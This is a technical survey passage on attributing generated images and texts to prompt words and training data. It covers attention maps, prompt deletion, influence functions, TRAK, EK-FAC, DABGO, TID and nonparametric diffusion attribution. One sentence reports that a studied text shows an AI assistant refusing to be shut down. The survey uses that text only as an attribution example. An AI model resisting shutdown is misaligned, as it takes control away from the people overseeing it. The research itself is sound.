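| Attention weights of FLUX | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| ConceptAttention on FLUX | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The gain over FLUX's own attention weights is large, but it was measured on real photographs, which no prompt produced. The researchers compressed each photograph, added noise up to the middle of the schedule and ran it through the network. The scores therefore show that the network's activations contain the location of a dog, not that the word "dog" put the dog there. ConceptAttention can produce a perfectly accurate map even for a word that had no effect on the picture, because its extra words are designed not to affect it.

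A map also depends on which other words the user lists, because the softmax makes the words compete for each patch. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) tested ConceptAttention with more words in the list and got an IoU of 0.65 on single-class Pascal VOC images, compared with 0.76 in the original test. They then used Shapley values to average each word's map over all subsets of the other words, which raised the IoU to 0.77. The averaging needs only one run of the network because it reuses stored vectors.

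Later work has improved segmentation scores. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) follows attention over two links instead of one and gets cleaner outlines from FLUX. *RefAM* (2025) reports better scores than ConceptAttention on the same benchmarks, but points out that ConceptAttention was a tool for interpretability, not practical segmentation. The two aims can conflict. If a network used the word "dog" only to place the head and derived the body from the head, a faithful map would cover only the head and score poorly.

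An attention map may outline part of an image neatly even when its token has no meaning. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that certain layers of multimodal diffusion transformers are especially good at tying words to regions. It also found that when the model generated pictures without a prompt, the attention maps of padding tokens, which only fill the unused length of a prompt, still divided the picture into meaningful regions.

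### Attention and effect

Attention is a reasonable place to look, because cross-attention is the only route from the prompt to the image in the kind of diffusion transformer that *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines. A token that gets zero weight at an image position can have no direct effect there. But a token with a large weight can also add almost nothing, if its value vector is close to zero. The weights at each position must also add up to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to that position.

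One DAAM experiment shows how much the values matter. Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and found that the map for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel. They then changed the adjective while forcing the network to reuse the attention weights from the first picture. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and became wooden with "wooden". The broad map had correctly suggested that the adjective affected the background. But the weights were the same each time, so they cannot explain the differences between the sheds.

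It is also unclear which word a token's map belongs to. The text encoder mixes information between tokens before the image network receives them, so the vector for "shovel" may already contain information from "rusty". *Follow the Flow* (2025) tested the effect of tokens by masking those it had classed as unrepresentative of the things in the prompt. Of the pictures that had matched their prompts before masking, 98% still matched afterwards, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. A softmax gives every token some weight, so all the masked tokens would have had attention maps, even though most pictures matched their prompts without them.

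Adding up the maps over the denoising steps also hides how they change from step to step. According to *D-Fusion* (2025), the maps are imprecise in the early steps, mark the positions of objects in the middle ones and move to details such as a cat's face near the end. A word with a weight of 0.5 for the first 5 of 30 steps and 0.05 after that would have the same average as a word with a constant weight of 0.125, though the first word may have settled the composition while the picture was still mostly noise. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore displays DAAM maps step by step.

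Averaging over heads also loses information, because some heads respond to a given concept more than others. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) therefore selects heads by their relevance to the concept before combining their maps.

### Deleting words and generating again

Deleting a word from the prompt and generating a new picture directly tests that word's effect. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* does this for models that edit a photograph according to an instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The method, gSMILE, removes different combinations of words, runs the model on each shortened instruction, and converts the pictures into embeddings with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. It then measures how far each picture is from the one made with the full instruction, using the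 Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution of numbers into another.

Finally, gSMILE fits a linear model to the distances. If $\Delta_j$ is the distance for the $j$-th shortened instruction and $z_{jk}$ is 1 when that instruction contains word $k$ and 0 otherwise, the method chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that minimize

$$\sum_j w_j\left(\Delta_j - \theta_0 - \sum_k \theta_k z_{jk}\right)^2$$

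The weight $w_j$ is larger for instructions that stay close to the original instruction. A strongly negative $\theta_k$ means that keeping word $k$ keeps the picture close to the original picture. The resulting heat map over the words of the instruction shows how much each word mattered, but not which part of the picture it affected.

With the editing model Instruct-Pix2Pix, "snowing" had by far the most influence. Across ten instructions, the scores separated keywords from other words with an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the keywords were the words the researcher expected to matter, so this is closer to a test of plausibility. The fit of the linear model gives a better idea of how far to trust the scores. In tests with 64 shortened instructions, the linear model accounted for 72% of the variation in distance for Instruct-Pix2Pix but only 13% for an inpainting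 model, so the coefficients for that model mean very little.

The fit also depends on the sample size and the distance measure, which have nothing to do with the generative model. With 32 shortened instructions, the linear model accounted for 78% of the variation for Instruct-Pix2Pix, and with 256 it accounted for 51%. A linear model fits a small sample more easily, so a good fit on few pictures can be misleading. In another test, using cosine distance for both the instructions and the pictures gave 76%, while using Wasserstein distance for both gave 95%. A distance measure that gives a better fit is not necessarily the right one, since it could be easy to predict and still miss the change the user cares about.

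### How the seed and the distance measure change the answer

An editing model gets most of an image's layout from the starting photograph, while a model that starts from noise gets much of it from the seed, which can hide the effect of a word in the prompt. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) measured this for 1,000 prompts in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, a study of how attackers steal prompts. They either replaced one style term and kept the seed, or kept the prompt and changed the seed. On LPIPS, a measure designed to match the differences people see, the median distance from the original image was about 0.4 for a new style term and 0.7 for a new seed. With CLIP embeddings, which capture more of a picture's subject matter, the medians were about 0.12 and 0.19.

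The measures sometimes differed on which change to an individual picture was bigger. In one example, the new seed made the bigger difference by LPIPS (0.70, against 0.54 for the new style term), but the new style term made the bigger difference by CLIP (0.22 against 0.12).

An invented example shows what this means for attribution. Take the prompt "red bus snow", delete one word at a time, and compare each new picture with the full-prompt picture from the same seed. Suppose the distances are as follows:

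| Deleted word | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| bus | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| snow | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Someone who tried only seed 2 would conclude that "snow" mattered most, perhaps because the bus is far away in a wide landscape in that seed's picture. With the other three seeds, "bus" ranked first. On average, "bus" leads "snow" by 0.05, but this difference varies so much between seeds that its standard error is 0.12, so four seeds are too few to tell which word matters more. If the variation stayed the same, reducing the standard error to half the difference would take more than 90 seeds. At four pictures per seed, that is over 360 pictures for a three-word prompt. For comparison, gSMILE took about 20 minutes to run 60 shortened instructions through Instruct-Pix2Pix once.

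Using a new seed for each deletion would make a word's effect harder to isolate. If two pictures from the full prompt typically differ by 0.6 when only the seed changes, deleting "red" might also give a distance of about 0.6, nearly all of it due to the seed. Even with the seed fixed, the ranking of words can depend on the distance measure. If snow covers half the picture, a measure that compares patches could rank "snow" first, while one that responds mainly to the subject could rank "bus" first. Both rankings would be correct for their own attribution target, so an investigator has to decide which kind of change to explain before choosing a measure.

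Even with enough seeds and a suitable measure, these methods only trace an image back to its prompt. Deleting "bus" can show that the word put a bus in the picture, and an attention map can show where the bus is. But neither method can explain why the bus is a double-decker with rounded corners if the prompt doesn't mention those details. The model learned what buses look like from its training images. Testing whether particular images mattered requires counterfactual retraining, which means retraining the model without them and generating a new picture from the same noise.

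## Estimating which training documents shaped a generated text

The letter to the landlord cites a statute that the prompt never mentioned. Someone looking for its source in the training data might find a housing charity's advice page that states the same rule. The page supports the claim, but the model may have learned the rule from other pages. A template letter might share a whole sentence with the output, but that sentence may be a stock phrase that the model would have written anyway. A document caused part of the letter only if removing it from the training data would have made that part less likely. People often treat support, resemblance and cause as the same thing, though each needs different evidence.

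Reading a document is enough to show that it contains a fact, and a text search is enough to show that it resembles a generated text. OLMoTrace, for example, searches trillions of training tokens for word-for-word matches with a language model's output. If it finds "within 14 days of the date of this letter", a phrase from a generated letter, in a template, the phrase was certainly in the training data. But OLMoTrace does not measure influence, so the match cannot show whether the template affected the letter. A search for exact matches would also miss a document that states the 14-day rule in other words, even if the model learned the rule from it.

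### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

The most direct measure of cause is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the attribution target when counterfactual retraining removes just one of the $n$ training documents. The target is usually the log-probability of the original text given the prompt. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $f(\theta)$ for the target. If training on everything gives the weights $\hat\theta$, and training without document $z$ gives $\hat\theta_{-z}$, the leave-one-out effect is

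$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

Measuring this for every document would take $n$ extra training runs. Influence functions estimate it from the existing model. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) sets out the derivation.

Training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$, where $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a document. Now give document $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimizes $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient is zero:

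$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

If the weights have moved by only a small amount $\Delta$, the first term is roughly $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The second term is roughly $\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, so

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

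Each document has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting $\Delta$ by the gradient of the target gives the estimate:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of the training loss on the document gives the direction in which the weights would move if the document were removed from the training data. The inverse Hessian reduces this movement in directions where the average loss would rise steeply. The gradient of the target then converts the movement into a change in the log-probability of the letter. A negative result means that the letter would be less probable without the document.

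A model with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to check the formula. Let the training documents be the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and let the loss on a document $z$ be $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$. The best weight is then their mean, 3. The Hessian is 1, and if the target is the weight itself, its gradient is also 1. The gradient of the loss for the number 6 is $3-6=-3$, so the estimated effect of removing it is $\frac13 \times 1 \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true effect is $1.5-3=-1.5$.

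The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with all three numbers present. Removing the 6 also removes a third of the curvature, which lets the weight move further. Dividing the estimate by 1 minus the removed point's leverage corrects this. In this example, the leverage is the point's share of the total curvature, 1/3, and $-1/(1-\frac13)$ gives exactly −1.5. With a million numbers, each would have a leverage of one in a million and the correction would be negligible, but language models have far more serious sources of error.

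### Why the estimate can fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. In a large neural network, many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and engineers usually stop training before the weights settle. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier studies that found discrepancies between the estimates and the results of actual leave-one-out retraining, including one from 2020 that called influence functions fragile.

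Their own tests on image classifiers indicate how large the errors can be. They trained models on 100 random halves of each dataset, summed the influence scores of the examples in each half, and checked whether the sums ranked the models' outputs correctly. The average rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.50 on the four datasets, which is much better than chance but leaves a lot unexplained.

One response to the criticism that influence estimates are fragile is to change what they approximate. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse exists. The resulting score approximates the effect of a more modest experiment, which adjusts the trained model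 to fit one document slightly better, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or its weights. This experiment, known as the proximal Bregman response function, makes sense even if training never finished.

Adjusting a finished model to estimate a document's influence is different from training a model without that document. Grosse and colleagues expected their scores to miss cases in which training reorganizes the network, such as when complex circuits form, and they did not test how well adjusting a finished model reflects such changes.

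Actual retraining is also an imperfect standard, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models if their random seeds differ. If the effect of one document is smaller than that difference, measuring it reliably would take many runs with the document and many without it.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store. Iterative methods avoid storing the matrix, but they often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and they must be rerun for every new attribution target.

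Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which does most of its computation once per model. It treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of the curvature matrix with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. One matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 17 million in total. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions given by these matrices but remeasures the size of the gradients along each one, which adds 4 million numbers in this example.

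TRAK, another method from 2023, instead multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, a technique called random projection. Dot products between the short vectors stay close to those between the originals, and the curvature matrix becomes small enough to invert. If the short vectors have 1,000 entries, for instance, the matrix has only a million.

The method that takes the least compute leaves out the curvature and uses the dot product of the two gradients. On a language model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that this gradient similarity agreed less well with the substitute experiment than EK-FAC did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method. The passages that gradient similarity ranked highest had no noticeable connection with the text they were supposed to explain.

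All three methods still need a gradient for every candidate document. Computing these for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining the model, which for large models meant millions of dollars even in 2023. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a keyword search to narrow the candidates to 10,000 passages per output, but this can miss documents that influenced the output without sharing its words. In other experiments, they computed each training passage's gradient once and compared it with compressed gradients from many outputs, so they didn't have to recompute it for each output.

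### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

With these savings, Grosse and colleagues could study four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million. In most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million 512-token passages, a fraction of the training data.

Their best-known finding is that influence became more abstract as models grew larger. In one text they examined, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the smallest model, all of the 20 highest-scoring passages shared short strings of words with this text, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene with a computer named Hal, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. For a school maths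 problem about selling clips, the smallest model's top passages included one from a lawsuit about the clips on an elevator, while the largest model's included solutions to similar maths problems.

A test with translated texts supported the same conclusion. The researchers took the English passages that most influenced two English texts and measured how much those passages influenced Korean and Turkish versions of those texts. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

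These comparisons rely heavily on people reading selected passages. The researchers usually left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they could not tell whether those passages' scores were wrong. They also studied pretrained models, although an assistant model with further training generated many of the replies. At best, the scores show which documents helped make a reply possible, not why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

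A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A document that says "George Washington was the first President" would therefore have little influence on how the model completes "The first President of the United States was", even though it contains the answer.

### Keyword search and influence scores on fact tracing

Researchers often test attribution methods by fact tracing, which means finding the training documents that state a fact the model has produced. A common baseline is BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. Although BM25 does not use the model, it has outperformed gradient-based methods on some benchmarks but not others.

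Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a controlled test to find out why. They taught the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents stating them. Some facts were about made-up functions that always return the same value, and others were rules for sorting objects into queues. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact and sometimes added distractors, which copied the format of the test question but described an irrelevant function. They measured the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appeared among the top $N$ results.

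When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method got above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, mainly because each function had a unique name and each rule had its own vocabulary, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

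Much of the trouble with the gradient-based methods came from how they score a document. They average over all its tokens, though only a few may state the fact. The usual loss, $-\log p$, also plays down tokens that the model predicts with confidence. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

If the model has learned a fact so well that it gives the right word a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ is only 0.01, so the word that states the fact can contribute almost nothing to the document's score.

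Yu and colleagues used the negative log-odds as the loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per function and distractors, gradient similarity's share rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the new loss alone, to 0.30 with the top-ten rule alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across all the tasks, the combination improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. So BM25's lead was partly due to a correctable flaw in the influence scores. But the number of tokens to keep is a new setting, and choosing it requires right answers that nobody has outside such tests.

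Search methods do worse when shared words are misleading. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) created FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things. They also made paraphrases of the articles and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name and style but delete or change the facts needed to answer questions about it. They continued training nine language models, of about one to eight billion parameters, on this material. They then asked the models questions about the articles and tried to find the source of each answer.

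The best of eleven search methods placed a correct document in the top ten for 56% of plainly worded questions, but for only 12% of questions rewritten in an indirect form. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained on answers with known sources did better, at 77% and 18%. The ranking model uses the language model's activations or text embeddings as input, and its training examples included anti-documents as wrong answers. The team tested it on articles outside its training examples but from the same collection. An investigator working on an ordinary model would rarely have so many answers with known sources to train it on.

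DataDignity did not test influence functions, so its results don't show whether they would handle anti-documents better. It also counts a document as correct if the document supports the answer. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of this support, not proof that the document caused the answer. The training data included paraphrases of the same facts, so removing the top-ranked article might not have changed the answer.

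### Removing documents with high scores

A document can also top a ranking of influence scores yet have hardly any effect. On the scale Grosse and colleagues used, a score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of a passage to the training data would make the whole reply about 11% more probable. For eight texts they examined with the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The replies seem to have depended on many passages, each with a small effect. With the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the text.

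Even these small effects may not appear when someone changes the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. Duplicates and other interactions between training examples could explain some of this.

The strongest reply comes from experiments that remove many high-scoring documents at once. Yu and colleagues did this with FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of factual questions, then retrained the model and measured the drop in its accuracy. At the largest number of removals, removing the documents chosen by standard EK-FAC lowered accuracy by 30%, compared with 8% for TRAK and 7% for gradient similarity. Using the negative log-odds loss increased the drop for TRAK to 40%. With both changes, the drop was 46% for EK-FAC and 23% for gradient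 similarity. High scores can therefore identify documents that matter as a group, but how well they do so depends heavily on the loss.

Checks of this kind take so much computing time that few studies can include many of them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and testing its scores by retraining took about 5,700 hours of GPU time.

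### Bidirectional gradient optimization

Another way to save computing time is to measure how training on the output would affect the model's predictions of the training documents, instead of estimating how each document affected the output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. The influence formula gives some reason to expect similar answers from the two approaches. The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the document and the output doesn't change the size of the product, provided both gradients are of the same kind of loss.

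Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the trained model. Ten small training steps make the generated text more probable in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less probable in the other. A simple estimate of curvature limits changes to weights that matter for the rest of the training data. If the resulting weights are $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$, a training passage $x$ gets the score

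$$|L(x,\theta_-) - L(x,\theta_+)|$$

A passage with a loss of 3.2 in one copy and 3.5 in the other would score 0.3. The method only has to run each passage through the two copies, without computing a gradient for it.

Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models similar to GPT-2, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of old books. They used each method in the table to find the passages that seemed to have influenced a generated text most, trained the model on those passages for one step, and measured how much the text's probability changed. The table gives the average change as a percentage of the original probability. TrackStar compares gradients, and Gecko searches by text embeddings.

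| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top passage | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

BM25 found the single most effective Wikipedia passage, probably because generated factual sentences share many words with their sources. DABGO's advantage was clearest with the books, where the aim was to trace style as well as content. When the prompt was a sentence from a novel by Edward P. Roe, DABGO's top passage was a first-person battle scene from the same novel, while BM25's came from an unrelated romance.

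The test favours DABGO because both measure how strongly training on one text changes the model's predictions of another. Both ignore the direction of the change, so a passage that makes the text less probable can rank as high as one that makes it more probable. In the model trained on books, even random passages changed the probability by more than 40%.

Retraining without the chosen passages is a better test of cause. For each of four texts from the book model, the researchers retrained without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages. On average, removing DABGO's choices worsened the model's predictions of the texts more than removing those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This is encouraging, but the test covered very few texts and used a model that is tiny by current standards. DABGO also needs two full passes through the training data, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for models trained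 on hundreds of billions of tokens.

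## Estimating which training images shaped a generated image

An image generated from the prompt "red bus snow" may show a double-decker with rounded corners, though the prompt mentions neither detail. Estimating which training images account for such details requires an attribution target, and diffusion models have no obvious one. A language model assigns a log-probability to any text, but a diffusion model only predicts the noise at each denoising step. Researchers can estimate a finished image's probability from these predictions, but the usual estimate has high variance.

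### Why the training loss can mislead

The easiest number to use is the loss that engineers minimize in training. For a picture $x_0$, it is the squared error of the noise prediction, averaged over steps $t$ and noise $\epsilon$:

$$L(x_0,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps of added noise. Averaging over all possible noise is infeasible, so every gradient of this loss is estimated from a random sample. If the training image is lightly noised and the generated image is heavily noised, their gradients may differ mainly because of the noise.

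The loss also measures how far the prediction is from the noise that was added, whereas the generated image depends only on the prediction. Suppose the noise at one pixel is 1, and removing a training image shifts the model's prediction from 0.8 to 1.2. The loss is 0.04 before and after, despite the large shift. At another pixel the noise is 3, and the prediction shifts only from 0 to 0.1, but the loss falls from 9 to 8.41.

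Early methods used the loss anyway. In 2023, Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, to estimate how each training image affects a diffusion model's loss. A year later, Zheng and colleagues got better results with D-TRAK, which instead differentiates the squared size of the network's output, $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. This choice is hard to justify in theory because the squared size does not depend on whether the prediction is right. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2025) describes D-TRAK as using the gradients of the "wrong" output function.

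D-TRAK still predicts changes in the loss much better than TRAK, even though TRAK differentiates the loss itself. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, compared the two using the same kind of random-halves test that Zhu and Cangelosi applied to image classifiers, but checked how well the scores ranked the models' losses on a picture. For pictures generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, the average rank correlation was 0.02 for TRAK and 0.11 for D-TRAK. For CelebA, a set of face images, it was 0.07 for TRAK and 0.17 for D-TRAK. These correlations are well below those for image classifiers.

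K-FAC influence, published by Mlodozeniec and colleagues in 2025, kept the loss and other proxies for the picture's probability but improved the estimate of curvature with Kronecker products, much as EK-FAC does for language models. DAS (diffusion attribution score), published by Lin and colleagues the same year, instead estimates how far the model's whole distribution of images would shift if a given training image were left out of training. For the standard kind of diffusion model, this shift is measured by the squared difference between the noise predictions of the models trained with and without the image. In the example above, the squared difference is 0.16 at the first pixel and 0.01 at the second, which puts the changes in the right order.

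### Comparing score functions

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, extended this idea to other kinds of diffusion model. They pointed out that DAS, despite its starting point, still computes gradients of the denoising loss. Their own method, TID (training-data influence via score discrepancy), is built on the score function, which gives the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. In the standard formulation, the score function is the predicted noise with its sign reversed and its size rescaled:

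$$s_\theta(x_t,t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Let $s_\theta$ be the score function of the original model and $s_{\theta\setminus i}$ that of a model retrained without training image $i$. TID takes the finished picture $\hat x$, adds noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$, and measures how much the two models disagree about the result:

$$\tau(i;\hat x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\left[\left\|s_\theta(\hat x_{\sigma,n};\sigma)-s_{\theta\setminus i}(\hat x_{\sigma,n};\sigma)\right\|^2\right]$$

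This measure is local because it compares the models only on noisy versions of the original picture, but a retrained model that starts from the same noise might diverge early and never pass through those versions.

Computing $\tau$ exactly would take one training run per image, so Liu and colleagues approximated it. Let $F_\theta$ be the raw output of the network, which differs from the score function only by a known rescaling and shift. If removing image $i$ changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta_i$, the output changes by roughly its gradient times $\Delta\theta_i$. But the output has thousands of values, one for each colour of each pixel, and a gradient for each would be too much to compute. TID therefore adds up all the values and takes the gradient of the sum, written $g$. A single step of Newton's method, a standard way of approaching a minimum, then gives the change in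 the weights:

$$\Delta\theta_i \approx -\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}\,G^{-1}g(x_i)$$

The matrix $G$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the training data and does the job that the Hessian does in an influence function. The residual $r_i$ is the model's error on image $i$, and $h_i$ is the image's leverage. Liu and colleagues dropped the fraction because it made almost no difference to the ranking. What remains is

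$$\tau(i;\hat x)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\left[w_\sigma\left(g(\hat x)^\top G^{-1}g(x_i)\right)^2\right]$$

where $w_\sigma$ depends only on the noise level. Engineers call this a preconditioned gradient similarity, meaning a dot product of two gradients adjusted for curvature. Suppose the model has two weights, the gradient for the generated bus is (1, 1), and two training photographs have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). The plain dot product is 2 for both. If most training images have large gradients on the first weight, so that $G$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the products become 0.5 and 2. After squaring, the second photograph scores 16 times as much as the first, because its gradient is less like everyone else's.

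Squaring in the formula removes the sign, so TID, like DABGO, does not measure the direction of an effect. Adding up the outputs can also hide a change. If removing a training image would make the left half of the prediction brighter and the right half darker by the same amount, the sum would stay the same.

In practice, TID adds the same noise to the generated image and every training image at each of 32 noise levels. It also drops $w_\sigma$ and rescales the gradients so that images with unusually large ones do not dominate.

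TID still reduces the effect of a training image to one number. Scarvelis and Solomon tried to predict the changed picture itself. Suppose engineers mix a few new images into the training data. If $\rho_t$ and $\nu_t$ are the probability densities of noisy old and new images at step $t$, the ideal score function changes at the rate

$$\frac{\nu_t(x)}{\rho_t(x)}\left(s^{\nu}_t(x)-s^{\rho}_t(x)\right)$$

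The term in brackets is the difference between the score function for the new images alone and the score function for the old images. The ratio gives this difference the most weight where a noisy image looks more like the new images than the old ones. Tracking the change through all the denoising steps predicts how each pixel would change, without requiring access to the model's weights.

To test the formula, Scarvelis and Solomon retrained a model of faces on data that gave 10% of the weight to pictures resembling "a photo of an old man". The median correlation between predicted and actual pixel changes was 0.46, compared with 0.04 for a baseline that matched generated pictures to the new training data. On handwritten digits, the correlations were 0.31 for the formula and 0.15 for the baseline. The formula assumes that the model has learned the ideal score function for its training data,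 but engineers usually stop training well before that point to prevent memorization. Predictions were better for models fine-tuned on the new images alone, with correlations of 0.66 for faces and 0.51 for digits.

### Unlearning and fast embeddings

MUCS, which Serrà and colleagues introduced in 2026, works backwards from the generated image, much as DABGO works backwards from generated text. It fine-tunes the model to unlearn that image and measures how the loss on each training image changes. This avoids computing gradients for the training images, but each generated image needs a separate fine-tuning run and pass through the training set.

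TID also takes a lot of computation. Storing the gradient information for CIFAR-10 would take about a petabyte, so TID recomputes it for every batch of generated pictures. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small network, TIDE (TID embeddings), to approximate its rankings. (An autoencoder for diffusion models has the same name but is unrelated.) They add the same noise to all 128 training images in a batch and run the frozen diffusion model once forwards and once backwards. The gradients give a TID value for every pair of images. The small network turns the activations from the same run into an embedding of 768 numbers per image, and is trained so that the cosine similarities between embeddings rank the pairs as TID does. Training penalizes mistakes near the top of a ranking more heavily.

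After that, attribution becomes a search for the nearest embeddings. For generated pictures, which TIDE never saw in training, its rankings correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89. Preparation took 4 to 10 hours on one GPU, depending on the dataset. Each query then took milliseconds, less time than generating the picture, and required ten thousand to a hundred thousand times less computation than with TID. TIDE works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

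### Attribution without the model

Zhao and colleagues developed nonparametric diffusion attribution (NDA), which requires the training images but not the model. It relies on the score function of an ideal denoiser. Given a noisy picture and a finite training set, this function points towards a weighted average of the training images, with each image weighted by the probability that the noisy picture came from it. A model that followed this function exactly would only reproduce its training images. In 2024, Kamb and Ganguli derived a version that works on small patches, so a new picture can combine the wheel of one bus with the window of another.

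NDA uses the patch weights as a measure of influence. For a noisy patch $x_t$ from the generated picture, training patch $u$ gets the weight

$$W(u\mid x_t)=\frac{\exp\left(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\|^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\|^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}$$

where the sum covers all training patches. With only two training patches, at squared distances of 2 and 4, the closer one gets 88% of the weight when the noise variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5. When the variance is 0.9, it gets 75%, because more noise makes it harder to tell which patch the noisy one came from. NDA adds up the 100 largest weights from each training image for every position in the picture, then averages over five noise levels. The result shows which parts of a training image match which parts of the generated picture.

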